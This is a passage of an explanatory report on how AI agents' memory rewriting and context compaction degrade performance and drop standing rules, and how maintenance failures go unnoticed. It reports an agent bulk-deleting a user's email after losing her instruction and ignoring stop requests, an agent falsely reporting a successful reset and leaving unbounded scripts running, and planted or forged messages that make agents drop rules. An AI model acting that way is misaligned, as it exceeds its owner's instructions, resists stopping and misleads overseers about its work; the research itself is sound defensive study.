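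A larger test used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least half the time without memory, again with ten runs. Average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. The small drop in the average after one round hid much of the damage. Without memory, the model solved every puzzle in at least one of its ten runs. After one round, it never solved 11 of them, so it must have averaged about 83% on the other 22. Memory had made the model more reliable on most of the puzzles but unable to solve the other third.

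### Forced, optional and no consolidation

The researchers also varied how much choice the model had. Under forced consolidation, it had to turn every batch of puzzles into lessons, and the examples then disappeared. Under optional consolidation, it could keep an example, delete it or turn it into a lesson. With consolidation switched off, it could only keep or delete examples.

In the main runs, agents with consolidation switched off did at least as well as agents that could choose whether to consolidate, and both generally did better than agents forced to consolidate. Agents given the choice mostly kept examples and wrote few lessons. When the researchers let them read only the lessons, their accuracy fell to the level without memory.

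According to the paper's abstract, agents with the option were twice as accurate as agents forced to consolidate, but ten repeated runs don't show a consistent advantage. The table gives accuracy on test puzzles after 400 training puzzles.

| Puzzles per update | Forced | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.2% | 49.0% |
| 8 | 47.8% | 39.8% |
| 32 | 59.0% | 55.4% |

The model scored 38.6% with no memory and 76.6% when given all the worked examples. Keeping the examples helped far more than letting the model decide when to consolidate.

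Results on more everyday tasks are similar but less consistent. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory, 91% with records of past attempts, and between 57% and 75% with three published methods for writing lessons. In AppWorld, which simulates phone apps, lessons sometimes worked better than records. The records in these tests were summaries of individual attempts, so the results are evidence against merging attempts into general lessons but provide little evidence against summarising each attempt separately.

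### Newer models rise and then fall

Zhang and colleagues tested whether stronger models avoid the problem by giving four of them full control of their own memory in OpenCode, a coding agent. Each model could inspect, revise and delete entries.

| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 updates | Updates at best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% | 64 |
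| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% | 128 |

All four models improved and then declined. The drop from each model's best score somewhat overstates the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually followed by a lower one. The test also had only 50 puzzles, so GPT-5.5's 12-point drop amounts to six puzzles. Comparing the final scores with the scores without memory is safer. By that measure, two models ended ten points worse, one ended level, and Claude Sonnet 5 ended eight points better.

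Long prompts can't account for the decline, because padding the prompt with unrelated puzzles, up to about 790,000 tokens, lowered accuracy by fewer than four points. An automatic search for a better prompt raised accuracy on a damaged memory from 47.9% to 66.3%. The best prompt it found instructed the model to treat the memory as a tentative hint and to ignore it when it conflicted with the examples.

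### How the lessons go bad

Zhang and colleagues identify three mechanisms. The first is grouping experiences that don't belong together. When the model could keep examples, it needed 568 of them before its store covered all six puzzle families. Under forced consolidation, it had to write lessons from each batch of eight examples, and it regularly merged different families into one rule.

Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In one ALFWorld run, GPT-5.4 wrote a good starting memory and the much weaker GPT-5-nano then rewrote it 200 times. An agent completed 41 of 48 tasks with the starting memory, 22 with the final one, and 19 with no memory. By the end, 21 of the 38 entries opened with advice to light up objects with a desk lamp, which is relevant to only 8 of the 48 tasks, and useful advice about cooling and cleaning objects was gone. The number of entries had stayed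 between 38 and 50 for most of the run, so counting them would not have revealed the decline.

In a similar run, a single update merged 50 entries into one, and the number of tasks the same agent completed fell from 37 to 24. OpenClaw's limit on lost entries would probably have blocked that update, but it might well have let the desk lamp take over gradually.

The remaining mechanism is overfitting. After repeated practice on one family of puzzles, the agent could still solve the exact puzzles it had seen but failed on simple variations.

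A separate experiment looked at which part of an update does the damage. GPT-5.4 processed the same puzzles in the same order, one at a time, with different restrictions on what it could do to its memory:

- With ordinary updates, it scored 43.2%.
- When it could only add entries, it scored 50.0%.
- When it could add and delete entries but not reword them, it scored 64.0%.
- When it could only add entries, and could not see the existing ones while doing so, it scored 70.0%.

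Rewording old entries therefore hurts, as does writing new ones with flawed old entries in view. The paper calls rewording the most damaging part, but each effect lowers the score by roughly 20 points here. Hiding the old entries is impractical because the model can't see what it has already written, so duplicates pile up. With eight puzzles per update, hiding the old entries slightly lowered accuracy.

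The paper attributes the remaining gap, from 70.0% to the 76.6% scored with worked examples, to information lost when the model first writes a lesson. The lost information may be mostly exact code, since examples described in ordinary language scored 70.4%.

Deleting a saved entry can improve an agent's performance. In a simulated online shop, one of an agent's eight saved procedures was to keep turning pages until something suitable appeared. Removing it raised the number of perfect purchases from 7 to 14 out of 50. Adding entries without ever rewording them therefore doesn't guarantee a good memory, and an agent's performance can decline as it accumulates rules that each looked acceptable when added.

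### An agent that remembered more after rewriting

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) found a large benefit from consolidation. The agent, Claude Opus 5.5, went through ten simulated days of conversation, each about 130,000 tokens long. Every night it updated its memory from the day's transcript, then lost access to the transcript. The memory could hold 19,500 tokens after the first night and 117,000 after the tenth.

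After the last night, the agent answered 76% of questions about the conversations correctly, compared with 14% for an agent that didn't rewrite its memory. On questions that needed facts from several conversations, the scores were 71% and zero. On new tasks, the agent that rewrote its memory acted on 53% to 64% of the facts that should have changed how it helped the user, while the other agent acted on 8%. These are averages over three conversation histories, and the scores on new tasks varied a lot between them.

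The comparison favours rewriting less than it seems to. The agent that didn't rewrite kept only the latest conversation that fitted within the size limit. By the end that was 117,000 of 1.3 million tokens, or 9%, so its score of 14% is about what one would expect. Zou showed that an organised summary of ten days works better than a nearly complete record of the last day, but didn't test an agent that could search all ten transcripts.

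| | Zhang and colleagues | Zou |
|---|---|---|
| What memory holds | Lessons for solving tasks | Facts about a user and past conversations |
| Number of updates | Up to 400 in the main puzzle test | 10 |
| Alternative to consolidation | All the worked examples | The latest 9% of the conversations |
| Main model | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 5.5 |

The kind of content probably matters as well. A fact like "The wedding is on the 28th" can survive many merges unchanged, but a lesson about solving puzzles has to state when it applies, which the model can easily get wrong. Zou's method was also gentler, because it kept entries the model didn't mention as they were, and its size limit removed details but never whole entries.

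The results may even fit on one curve. The four models in OpenCode reached their best scores after 32 to 128 updates, and Zou stopped after ten, when memory may still have been improving. Running Zou's experiment for several hundred nights would test this.

### How often to consolidate, and what to keep

Neither study supports consolidating after every task. In the puzzle test, updates covering 32 puzzles worked better than updates covering one, but updates covering eight were not consistently better. Nightly consolidation looks safe for ten nights with a strong model. If each nightly rewrite did as much damage as one of the OpenCode updates, decline would begin after one to four months. The comparison is loose because a nightly rewrite draws on far more material than a single puzzle. On this evidence, Claude Code's rule of waiting for 24 hours and five sessions seems sensible. Consolidating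 each type of task separately would probably help too, as it did in ALFWorld.

The case for keeping raw records is stronger than the case for any particular schedule. Agents did better with records than with lessons in most of the tests where the records fitted into the prompt. Where they don't fit, Zou's results suggest that the agent needs a consolidated memory to work from. An operator can still keep the records in storage and occasionally build a fresh memory from them, without showing the model the old one. This avoids building on earlier mistakes, and consolidating everything at once beat one-at-a-time updates in both the puzzle test and ALFWorld. A year of conversations as long as Zou's would take up roughly 200 megabytes, but rereading them would mean processing about 47 million tokens, so a full rebuild might be worth doing only a few times a year.

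The same records can be used to check for drift between rebuilds. A person or a second model can pick some entries at random, find the records behind each one, and check whether a later record contradicts it. This is easier in OpenClaw, which requires promoted entries to name their source. The check also has to look for cases where a rule doesn't apply. Many records would support using a desk lamp, and the mistake appears only in the records of tasks that didn't need one.

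Zou's study also measured the damage from a single night by having the agent answer questions in the evening, with the day's transcript available, and again the next morning from memory alone. With an accurate transcript, its score fell by 8 points overnight. An operator could run the same test with a fixed set of questions and investigate when the score falls more than usual.

The records themselves can be wrong. Zou also replaced details in 40% of the messages with plausible false ones before each nightly rewrite, and final recall dropped from 76% to 60%. The agent often stored the false version even when another message still had the true one. Passages of *Moby-Dick* inserted in the same share of messages did no consistent harm, because the model identified them as out of place. A full transcript would at least let someone find the two conflicting messages later, but Claude Code users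 would have to copy their transcripts elsewhere before the program deletes them.

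## Summaries that drop standing instructions

An agent can also lose a rule without any change to its memory or configuration files. If the user gave the rule only in conversation and the compaction summary omits it, the agent continues working without the rule.

According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the full conversation stays on disk and compaction changes only what the model sees on its next turn. This still changes the agent's state, because the summary persists and shapes its later work. A person investigating afterwards can use the copy on disk, but the agent has no particular reason to search old messages for a rule that its summary doesn't mention. OpenClaw doesn't announce routine compactions to the user by default.

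### The email to an outside lawyer

A standing instruction is a rule that a user or operator intends to apply to all of an agent's later work. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a rule against emailing anyone outside the company. Early in a session, someone asks it to send a draft contract to an outside lawyer. The agent refuses and sends the message to someone inside the company instead. It then reads files and calls tools until the conversation is long enough that the harness compacts it into a summary. The summary describes the work accurately but leaves out the rule. When the agent gets the same request again, it emails the contract to the lawyer.

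The model and the request are the same both times. The summary is good enough for continuing the task, so nothing has malfunctioned, unlike in Anthropic's context-clearing fault of April 2026. A summary can easily drop a rule from the start of a session because the rule is old and irrelevant to most of the steps in progress.

The wording of a summary prompt probably affects whether standing instructions are kept. One prompt in *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of compression methods, requires the objective and progress so far, the files examined or changed, the main observations and decisions, and the remaining work. None of these clearly covers a standing rule. The prompt in OpenAI's Codex, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces, calls for "constraints, or user preferences". Another format, in *Towards Reliable Context Compression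 for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), has a separate section for guardrails.

### Nine rules and one compaction

Chen built nine tasks to measure the effect. Each is a conversation that contains a rule, then harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. The request includes everything the agent needs, so missing information can't be the reason for a refusal. The agent answers with one simulated action, such as an email or a purchase, and a program checks whether that action is forbidden.

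Seven models did each task three times in each of seven set-ups, for a total of 1,323 episodes. The models never broke the rule when it was in view, but they broke it in 30% of episodes after a single compaction. Each result comes from 189 episodes.

| Model | Violations when nobody gave a rule | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
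| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

Compaction therefore removed roughly two-thirds of the rules' effect on average, but the models varied widely. DeepSeek and Kimi broke the rules more often after compaction than when they had never been given a rule. Chen attributes this to the summary presenting the pending task as normal while leaving out the rule. But each figure comes from only 27 episodes, and the gaps are six episodes for DeepSeek and three for Kimi, so they could be due to chance. The overall rise in violations after compaction is better supported, as it was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43) in a larger run with five of the models.

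### Company rules suffer most

Five of the nine rules were ones that a particular organisation might set, and compaction raised violations of these by an average of 50 points. The increase was 67 points for a rule that emails must be in English, 62 for the ban on outside recipients, 43 each for a $100 spending limit and a rule about where to send status reports, and 33 for a rule that restricted database work to one region.

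The other four rules were general safety norms, and violations of them rose by only 6 points on average. The rise was 14 points for deleting production data and 10 points for reading a private login key, but there was none for disclosing a customer's social security number or switching off audit logs. Models often refuse such requests because of their training, so it matters less if the summary drops the rule.

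This makes the problem easy to miss in testing. A developer who checks whether an agent still refuses to leak personal data after compaction will probably find that it does. But the same agent may have lost the instruction to get its owner's approval for every purchase over $100, which it could only have learned from the owner.

### Deletion or length?

Another possible explanation is that models give less weight to an old rule as a conversation grows. Chen cites work by Gamage that found such an effect. If length were the whole cause, a better summary wouldn't help much.

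Chen used a language model to judge whether each summary had kept the rule. Across 405 compacted conversations, agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it (90 cases), but broke it 38% of the time when the summary omitted it (315 cases). Some of these conversations contained planted text that encouraged the summarising model to omit the rule, so outsiders could exploit the same weakness. When Chen rechecked a sample, different judges agreed on only 62% to 83% of cases, but the rechecked results were almost the same.

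A direct test on GLM-5.1 is more convincing. The model never broke the rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time, and adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to zero. The two summaries differed only in whether they included the rule, so deletion alone can cause the failure. Length could still have an effect in much longer conversations. Claude Code's idle compaction, for instance, starts at 200,000 tokens by default, more than 30 times the length Chen tested.

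Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, using the five company rules. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule. Each figure is based on 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acting | GLM acting | Claude acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its summaries kept the rules. When it acted on DeepSeek's summaries, it broke the rules about half the time. Chen concludes that violations depend on the summarising model and not on the acting one. This goes a little too far. The choice of summariser mattered more, but the acting model also made a difference, since DeepSeek committed almost three times as many violations as Claude when each acted on DeepSeek's summaries.

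OpenClaw normally summarises with the model that runs the conversation, but a user can pick a different one, often to save money. The manual's examples include a small model that runs on the user's own machine. A user who has tested the main model carefully may never have tested the summariser.

### How far this carries over to real products

Chen deliberately put the rules where compaction could reach them. Many harnesses keep the system message, a block of instructions that the operator supplies to the model, out of compaction altogether. Chen compared four places for the same rule, using three models:

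- In the system message, compaction caused no rise in violations.
- In an instruction from the user, the rise was 50 points.
- In a memory entry, it was 45 points.
- In the output of a tool, such as a policy document that the agent had opened, it was 33 points.

The 30% figure therefore applies to rules that people state in conversation or that the agent loads as it works, when the harness has no other way of preserving them, and not to rules in a protected system message.

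The compaction was also aggressive. When Chen varied the length limit, a 300-word summary preserved 88% of the rules and led to violations in 7% of episodes, while a 15-word summary preserved 23% and led to violations in 28%. OpenClaw allows 16,000 characters by default, or roughly 2,500 words, but its summary may have to cover far more text. With a million-token context window, it compacts at 750,000 tokens, which makes the summary about half a percent as long as the original. It isn't clear whether the longer summary or the larger amount of text matters more.

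Long-running agents also compact their context more than once. In a separate test, violations rose from zero to 78% over four rounds of compaction. This resembles the damage from repeated memory rewriting, because each summary starts from the last one.

Chen also tested several existing frameworks for building agents, with 20 episodes for each combination of model and framework. DeepSeek broke the rule 65% of the time with a summarising step in LangGraph, 95% with LangMem's ready-made summariser, and every time with AutoGen's method, which discards the oldest messages. GLM, which never broke the rule in the main experiment, did so 70% of the time with LangMem. A method that always kept the oldest turn prevented every violation, because that turn contained the rule. It wouldn't protect a rule the user added later.

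In Claude Code, whether a rule survives compaction depends on where the user wrote it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program rereads the project's main instruction file, CLAUDE.md, and automatic memory from disk after compaction. Rules that apply only to certain files, and instruction files in subfolders, disappear until the agent opens a matching file. Anthropic lists reading, writing and editing such a file as triggers, but not deleting it. A rule such as "never delete anything in this folder" could therefore be absent when the agent is about to delete something there. Anthropic advises moving any rule that has to persist into the main file. Rules that the user gave in conversation but never wrote to a file survive only if the summary includes them.

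### The inbox that was too large

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost email in an accident that fits this pattern. She had asked her OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and had added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. She wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction. The blogger Simon Willison (2026) reproduces her posts.

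The agent began deleting email in bulk. A screenshot shows Yue asking the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then telling it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that the agent had deleted or archived hundreds of messages. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident.

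Yue's explanation is plausible, but she wasn't certain of it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find in the agent's files. She might have missed one, and hadn't worked that out yet. The agent's own account doesn't help much. When Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied that it did, and that it had violated the instruction. But her question had just repeated the instruction, so the agent could have answered this way even if the summary had dropped it.

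Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three recent orders to stop. Readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. None of the messages in the screenshot was just "stop", which may be why the agent kept going.

OpenClaw's current manual describes protections that would probably have helped in Yue's case. The summary keeps a copy of the user's active request, even through repeated compactions, and Yue's condition was part of her request. The program also quotes recent user messages word for word after the summary if there is room. A general rule from much earlier in the conversation is less protected. The automatic quality check covers the summary's structure, unanswered requests and exact identifiers, but has no separate check for standing rules. In a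 very long conversation, some of the user's older messages may not reach the summarising model, because its input has a size limit. If the summary times out, OpenClaw can drop the older messages without summarising them, and it puts no notice in the chat.

### Putting the rules back

Chen's remedy, called constraint pinning, has the harness copy the rules into a protected list, reinsert them word for word after every compaction, and check that they are still there. It requires no retraining of the model.

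The pinned rule took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token conversation. A hundred rules of that length would need about 4,700 tokens, which would fit easily in a large context window, although Chen tested at most 16 rules at once.

With pinning, violations fell to zero for all seven models in the main experiment, and stayed at zero when 15 irrelevant rules accompanied the relevant one. Pinning didn't make agents refuse too much either. They completed 99% of allowed requests with pinning and 90% when the rule simply stayed in the conversation.

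The main failure came from a message forged to look like the operator's replacement for the pinned rules. This message raised violations from zero to 17%, and labelling the pinned rules as the operator's own reduced the figure only to 10%. Genuine and forged updates both reach the model as text in the same conversation, and it can't reliably tell them apart. Chen argues that operators need a separate, trusted channel for changing the rules.

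Pinning also requires someone or something to recognise the rules. The rules in each of Chen's test conversations were explicit, and the paper excludes rules that a user only implies. Real instructions also often expire. Yue's condition was supposed to last until she approved the suggestions. A harness that kept inserting it after that would make the agent ask for approval it already had. If the harness removed the condition too early, the agent might clear the next inbox without asking. Users could avoid some of these problems if they could see and edit the list of pinned rules.

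OpenClaw's *Session management deep dive* describes a similar setting, off by default, that repeats chosen sections of its instruction file, AGENTS.md, after the summary. Another feature, on by default, prompts the agent to save important notes to memory shortly before compaction. This can preserve a rule that the summary drops, but only if the model recognises the rule as important.

A model can break a rule even when the rule is in its context. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as guidance, whereas Claude Code enforces permission settings whatever the model decides. VelvetShark, a blog by one of OpenClaw's maintainers, recommends both putting lasting rules in files and restricting the agent's tools. Software can easily enforce a spending limit or a list of permitted email domains, so those rules don't need to depend on a summary. Pinning is more useful for rules that require judgement, such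 as which emails are important enough to ask about.

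## How maintenance failures go unnoticed

An agent that loses a rule during compaction doesn't produce an error message. It keeps working, and its owner may learn of the loss only when the agent does what the rule forbade. Other maintenance routines can also fail without any visible error.

### Silent, latent and gray failures

A silent failure is a fault that no error or alert brings to the attention of anyone able to act on it. A failure can be silent even if the program records an error, as Knight Capital's did in 97 emails that staff didn't read. A crash in OpenClaw's nightly memory job would also be a silent failure if it left one line in a log file that the owner never opens.

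A latent fault is one that is present but hasn't had any effect yet. *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes one in Squid, a program that relays web traffic. Squid's configuration named a helper program that did not exist. Squid used that setting only when it rotated its logs, a routine maintenance task, so it ran normally for days. When it did rotate them, the error tied up the processor for more than seven hours, and diagnosis took 48 hours.

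Xu and colleagues then examined 182 settings that control error handling, backups, recovery and similar functions in six widely used programs. Of these, 107 (59%) had no dedicated check at startup, with the share ranging from 14.0% in the database MySQL to 93.2% in the file system HDFS. A missing check matters less if the program uses the setting at startup, because a wrong value then causes trouble immediately. Depending on the program, 4.7% to 38.6% of the settings were neither checked nor used at startup.

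At one large storage company, latent errors made up 47.6% of customers' configuration problems but 75% of the severe ones. This makes sense, because software uses its recovery settings only after something else has broken. An agent's rarely used skills carry a similar risk. If a background review damages the procedure for annual accounts in May, nothing goes wrong until the agent next follows it.

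In a gray failure, some observers can see the problem and others can't. Typically, users can't complete a task while the monitoring system shows everything as healthy. Lou, Huang and Smith (2020), in *Understanding, Detecting and Localizing Partial Failures in Large System Software*, studied 100 cases in which part of a program stopped working while the rest kept running. In 48 of them, some function was stuck but the program could still answer a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows only that it is running. The median time to diagnose a failure was six days and five hours, partly because the symptoms misled engineers.

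Fifteen of the 100 failures were silent, with effects such as lost or corrupted data. One was a fault in a cleanup routine in Mesos, a program that manages clusters of servers. When the routine removed old working folders, it could also delete data that users had stored permanently.

*Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems* (Lou, Jing and Huang, 2022) explains why gray and silent failures need different checks. A general-purpose check such as a timeout can reveal a gray failure, but finding a silent failure usually requires a check that specifies the correct result.

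### The alert never arrives

Late on 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted most of the company's main database by mistake. The engineer meant to clear the standby copy and ran the command on the wrong machine. About 300 GB had gone by the time the engineer stopped it, a second or two after noticing. Staff then went to look for the daily backups and found the storage empty. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) traces the reason through four steps:

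1. The backup job ran on an application server, not on the database server.
2. GitLab's software chose its version of the database tools by looking at the database files on the same machine. The application server had none, so the software defaulted to version 9.2.
3. The database was running version 9.6. The older backup tool stopped with an error.
4. The scheduler emailed a notice of the error. The notices didn't comply with DMARC, a standard for verifying the sender of an email, and the receiving server rejected them.

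Each part did roughly what its designers intended, including the mail server. GitLab also had a routine that deleted backups after a certain time. It presumably kept running while the new backups failed, which would explain why the storage was empty and not just out of date. A cleanup that kept the latest few copies, whatever their age, would have left something to restore.

The other safeguards were missing too. Engineers had already wiped the standby copy while trying to repair it. GitLab had not switched on disk snapshots for its database servers because staff assumed that the other backups were enough. The company could restore the database only because an engineer happened to have copied it by hand about six hours earlier to set up a test. Copying it back took around 18 hours. GitLab lost the changes made in the six hours after the copy, affecting roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments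 and 700 new user accounts.

The night also exposed a latent fault. At one point the database failed to restart because its connection limit was far too high. Somebody had set the limit to 8,000 almost a year before, and it had caused no trouble until then.

GitLab concluded that nobody had tested the backups because nobody was responsible for testing them. It planned to monitor the backups, test restoration automatically and assign an owner for the safety of its data. GitLab now tests restoring its application databases every day.

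The owner of an agent can easily end up in GitLab's position. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study of a group of OpenClaw agents. By default, OpenClaw's heartbeat prompted each agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. If nothing needed attention, the agent answered "HEARTBEAT_OK" and OpenClaw suppressed the message. The owner therefore heard nothing whether the agent was healthy or its heartbeat had stopped. Heartbeats and scheduled jobs were both buggy during the study. Tasks frequently failed to start, and often a person had to notice the failure and restart the job.

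### The agent reports success

Shapira and colleagues gave each agent its own machine, an email account, persistent memory and broad permission to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then tried to break the agents. The study documents individual cases and doesn't estimate how often they happen. People had asked for most of the actions, so these were not strictly self-maintenance routines. In several cases, though, the agent changed its own memory, settings or background jobs and gave a misleading account of the result.

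One agent, Ash, had received a made-up password from a researcher who was not its owner. The researcher asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting email, and after more requests it offered what it called a "nuclear" option, resetting the email account. The researcher approved this twice. Ash reported that the reset was complete, but it had wiped only the email setup on its own machine, which cut off its access to email. The owner opened the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

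The next day, when the owner asked for a summary of events, Ash repeated the false account in a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The post included the line "Nuclear options work". A memory routine that relied on the agent's own notes would probably have stored the same lesson.

In another case, a researcher objected that Ash had named him in a public post and demanded that it forget him. Ash removed names, email addresses and descriptions of research from its memory file and daily logs, then said "the record is gone". But the conversation was still in Ash's context, and Ash acknowledged in a private chat that it knew him. Someone who checked only the memory file would have found nothing wrong, because Ash had in fact deleted the information there.

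A third request was for Ash to write the time into a file and watch for the entry going out of date. Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition and announced "Setup Complete!". When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly listed the problems, including wasted resources, but left the two scripts running.

In a related test, the researchers told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is under 7,000 tokens a day, which would have cost too little to set off a spending alarm.

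False reports of success are more harmful than GitLab's missing alert emails because they give people a reason to stop checking. Ash's reset command ran successfully, and the mistake was to treat that as proof that the email no longer existed. The same mistake can occur in any routine that ends by printing "done", whether or not it uses a language model.

### Users notice a vague decline

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handles conversations that have been idle for more than an hour. By then, the stored copy that makes requests cheaper has expired, so the program was meant to reduce the cost of resuming by clearing the model's old reasoning once, when the user came back. That reasoning normally stays in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made an edit.

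Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that made the program clear the model's earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The model kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier actions.

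Users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but no error. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April, after taking more than a week to find and confirm the cause. There is no clear date for the first complaint about it, because Anthropic had already been investigating complaints since early March. Two other changes harmed quality in the same period:

| Change | Released | Fixed or reversed | Days in effect |
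|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default amount of reasoning | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Repeated clearing of old reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Each change affected different users at different times, so their combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Willison noted that two months of complaints turned out to be "grounded in real problems".

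The bug got past several human and automated code reviews, three kinds of automated test, and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and few tests are likely to wait that long. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to notice. One ran only inside Anthropic and affected how the server queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic later had two models review the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

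Quality is hard to measure, but a fault that lowers it often also changes something engineers can count. Besides the forgetfulness, this fault made requests cost more, because the program kept removing reasoning from the conversation and each request no longer matched the stored copy. Anthropic believes this caused separate reports of usage limits running out too fast. A graph of the stored copy's hit rate, limited to sessions that had once been idle, would probably have shown a sudden drop at the end of March.

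Anthropic had many users, and some of them posted specific examples that it could reproduce. When a single agent's memory is damaged, its owner has no other users' reports to compare against. A few bad answers in a week could come from chance, harder tasks, a new model, or a recent rewrite of the memory.

### Automation compensates until it cannot

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747, lost thrust in the outermost engine on its right wing. The uneven thrust pulled the plane to one side, and the autopilot kept correcting for this while the captain concentrated on the engine. According to the official findings reproduced in This Day in Aviation's *19 February 1985*, the captain left the autopilot on for too long, and it "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

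The plane then went into a descent, and the captain recovered only at 9,500 feet. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747SP-09 N4522V, Tuesday 19 February 1985* gives the peak force as 5.1 times gravity. The plane suffered major structural damage but landed safely in San Francisco, and two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, blamed the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and failure to monitor the flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor.

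The crew could have checked their instruments, but they didn't see the obvious sign, a roll to the right, because the autopilot was counteracting it. Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic discussion of the wider problem that automation leaves people to take over in the hardest situations with the least practice.

An agent's harness can hide trouble in much the same way. When a memory rewrite fails its checks, OpenClaw appends new entries instead, which is sensible for one night. If every rewrite failed for a month, the agent would still pick up new facts each day and its owner would see nothing unusual, while duplicates and outdated entries accumulated. A strong model can also work around a broken skill by improvising each time. The tasks cost more but still succeed until the owner switches to a cheaper model that can't improvise as well.

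Operators can catch maintenance failures that would otherwise go unnoticed by measuring how much work the automation does to get an acceptable result, as well as whether it gets one. For an agent, that means counting rejected rewrites, retries and automatic repairs. A count that rises for several weeks is worth investigating even if every task succeeded.

### How common silent failures are

The best figures come from ordinary software. In a 2022 study, Lou and colleagues sampled bug reports from nine widely used systems that run across many machines, such as databases and file systems. Of 747 reports of potential failures in real use, 268 (36%) described silent failures, in which the system broke one of its guarantees but kept running without an explicit error. The paper gives 39%, the average of the nine systems' percentages, which ranged from 20% to 57%.

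Lou and colleagues examined 109 of these failures in detail. They found that 23% appeared only during maintenance, such as upgrading the system, removing a machine from the cluster or merging stored files. They suggest that systems run in a different mode during such work, which exposes rare bugs. Better test coverage would not have been enough, because in 73% of the cases the developers already had a test for the guarantee that the system violated. Those tests used different timing, settings or sequences of events. In 40% of the cases the system met the guarantee at first and violated it later, so a single check straight after the operation would have missed the failure.

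In all 34 cases where users explained how they noticed the failure, the sign was indirect. About a third saw an error in another request, and the rest saw something strange in logs, files or the performance of other tasks. For instance, users of the database Cassandra found markers for deleted data in a table from which they had never deleted anything. They cancelled the data migration they were running, and one of them wrote that they had been "quite lucky".

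MongoDB had the lowest share of silent failures, at 20%. Its developers leave many internal checks switched on in the released version, and the program crashes if one fails, which has happened to some users after upgrading. One system out of nine is weak evidence, but the approach makes sense where a crash does less harm than weeks of wrong data. That is nearly always true of a nightly memory job, because the agent can use yesterday's memory for another day.

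At first sight, Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* suggests that slow deterioration is a small problem. Google tabulated what set off its outages, using a sample of thousands of postmortems from 2010 to 2017:

| Trigger | Share of outages |
|---|---|
| Release of a new program version | 37% |
| Release of a configuration change | 31% |
| Change in users' behaviour | 9% |
| Processing pipeline | 6% |
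| Change by a service provider | 5% |
| Gradual loss of performance | 5% |
| Capacity management | 5% |
| Hardware | 2% |

But companies write postmortems only for failures they know about. Engineers can easily connect an outage to a release that happened ten minutes earlier, while a slow decline may never cause anything that staff would call an outage. The table is good evidence that changes cause most of the outages companies notice, but it gives little information about how many failures they miss.

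Lou and colleagues point out the same bias in their own sample, which contains only cases that users spotted and reported. The bias is even clearer at GitLab, which discovered its failed backups because an engineer deleted the database by mistake. Otherwise, the backups might have kept failing for months, and there would have been no postmortem. Agents' maintenance failures are probably reported even less often, since a person whose assistant has forgotten something has little reason to publish an account of it and may have no earlier version of the memory for comparison.

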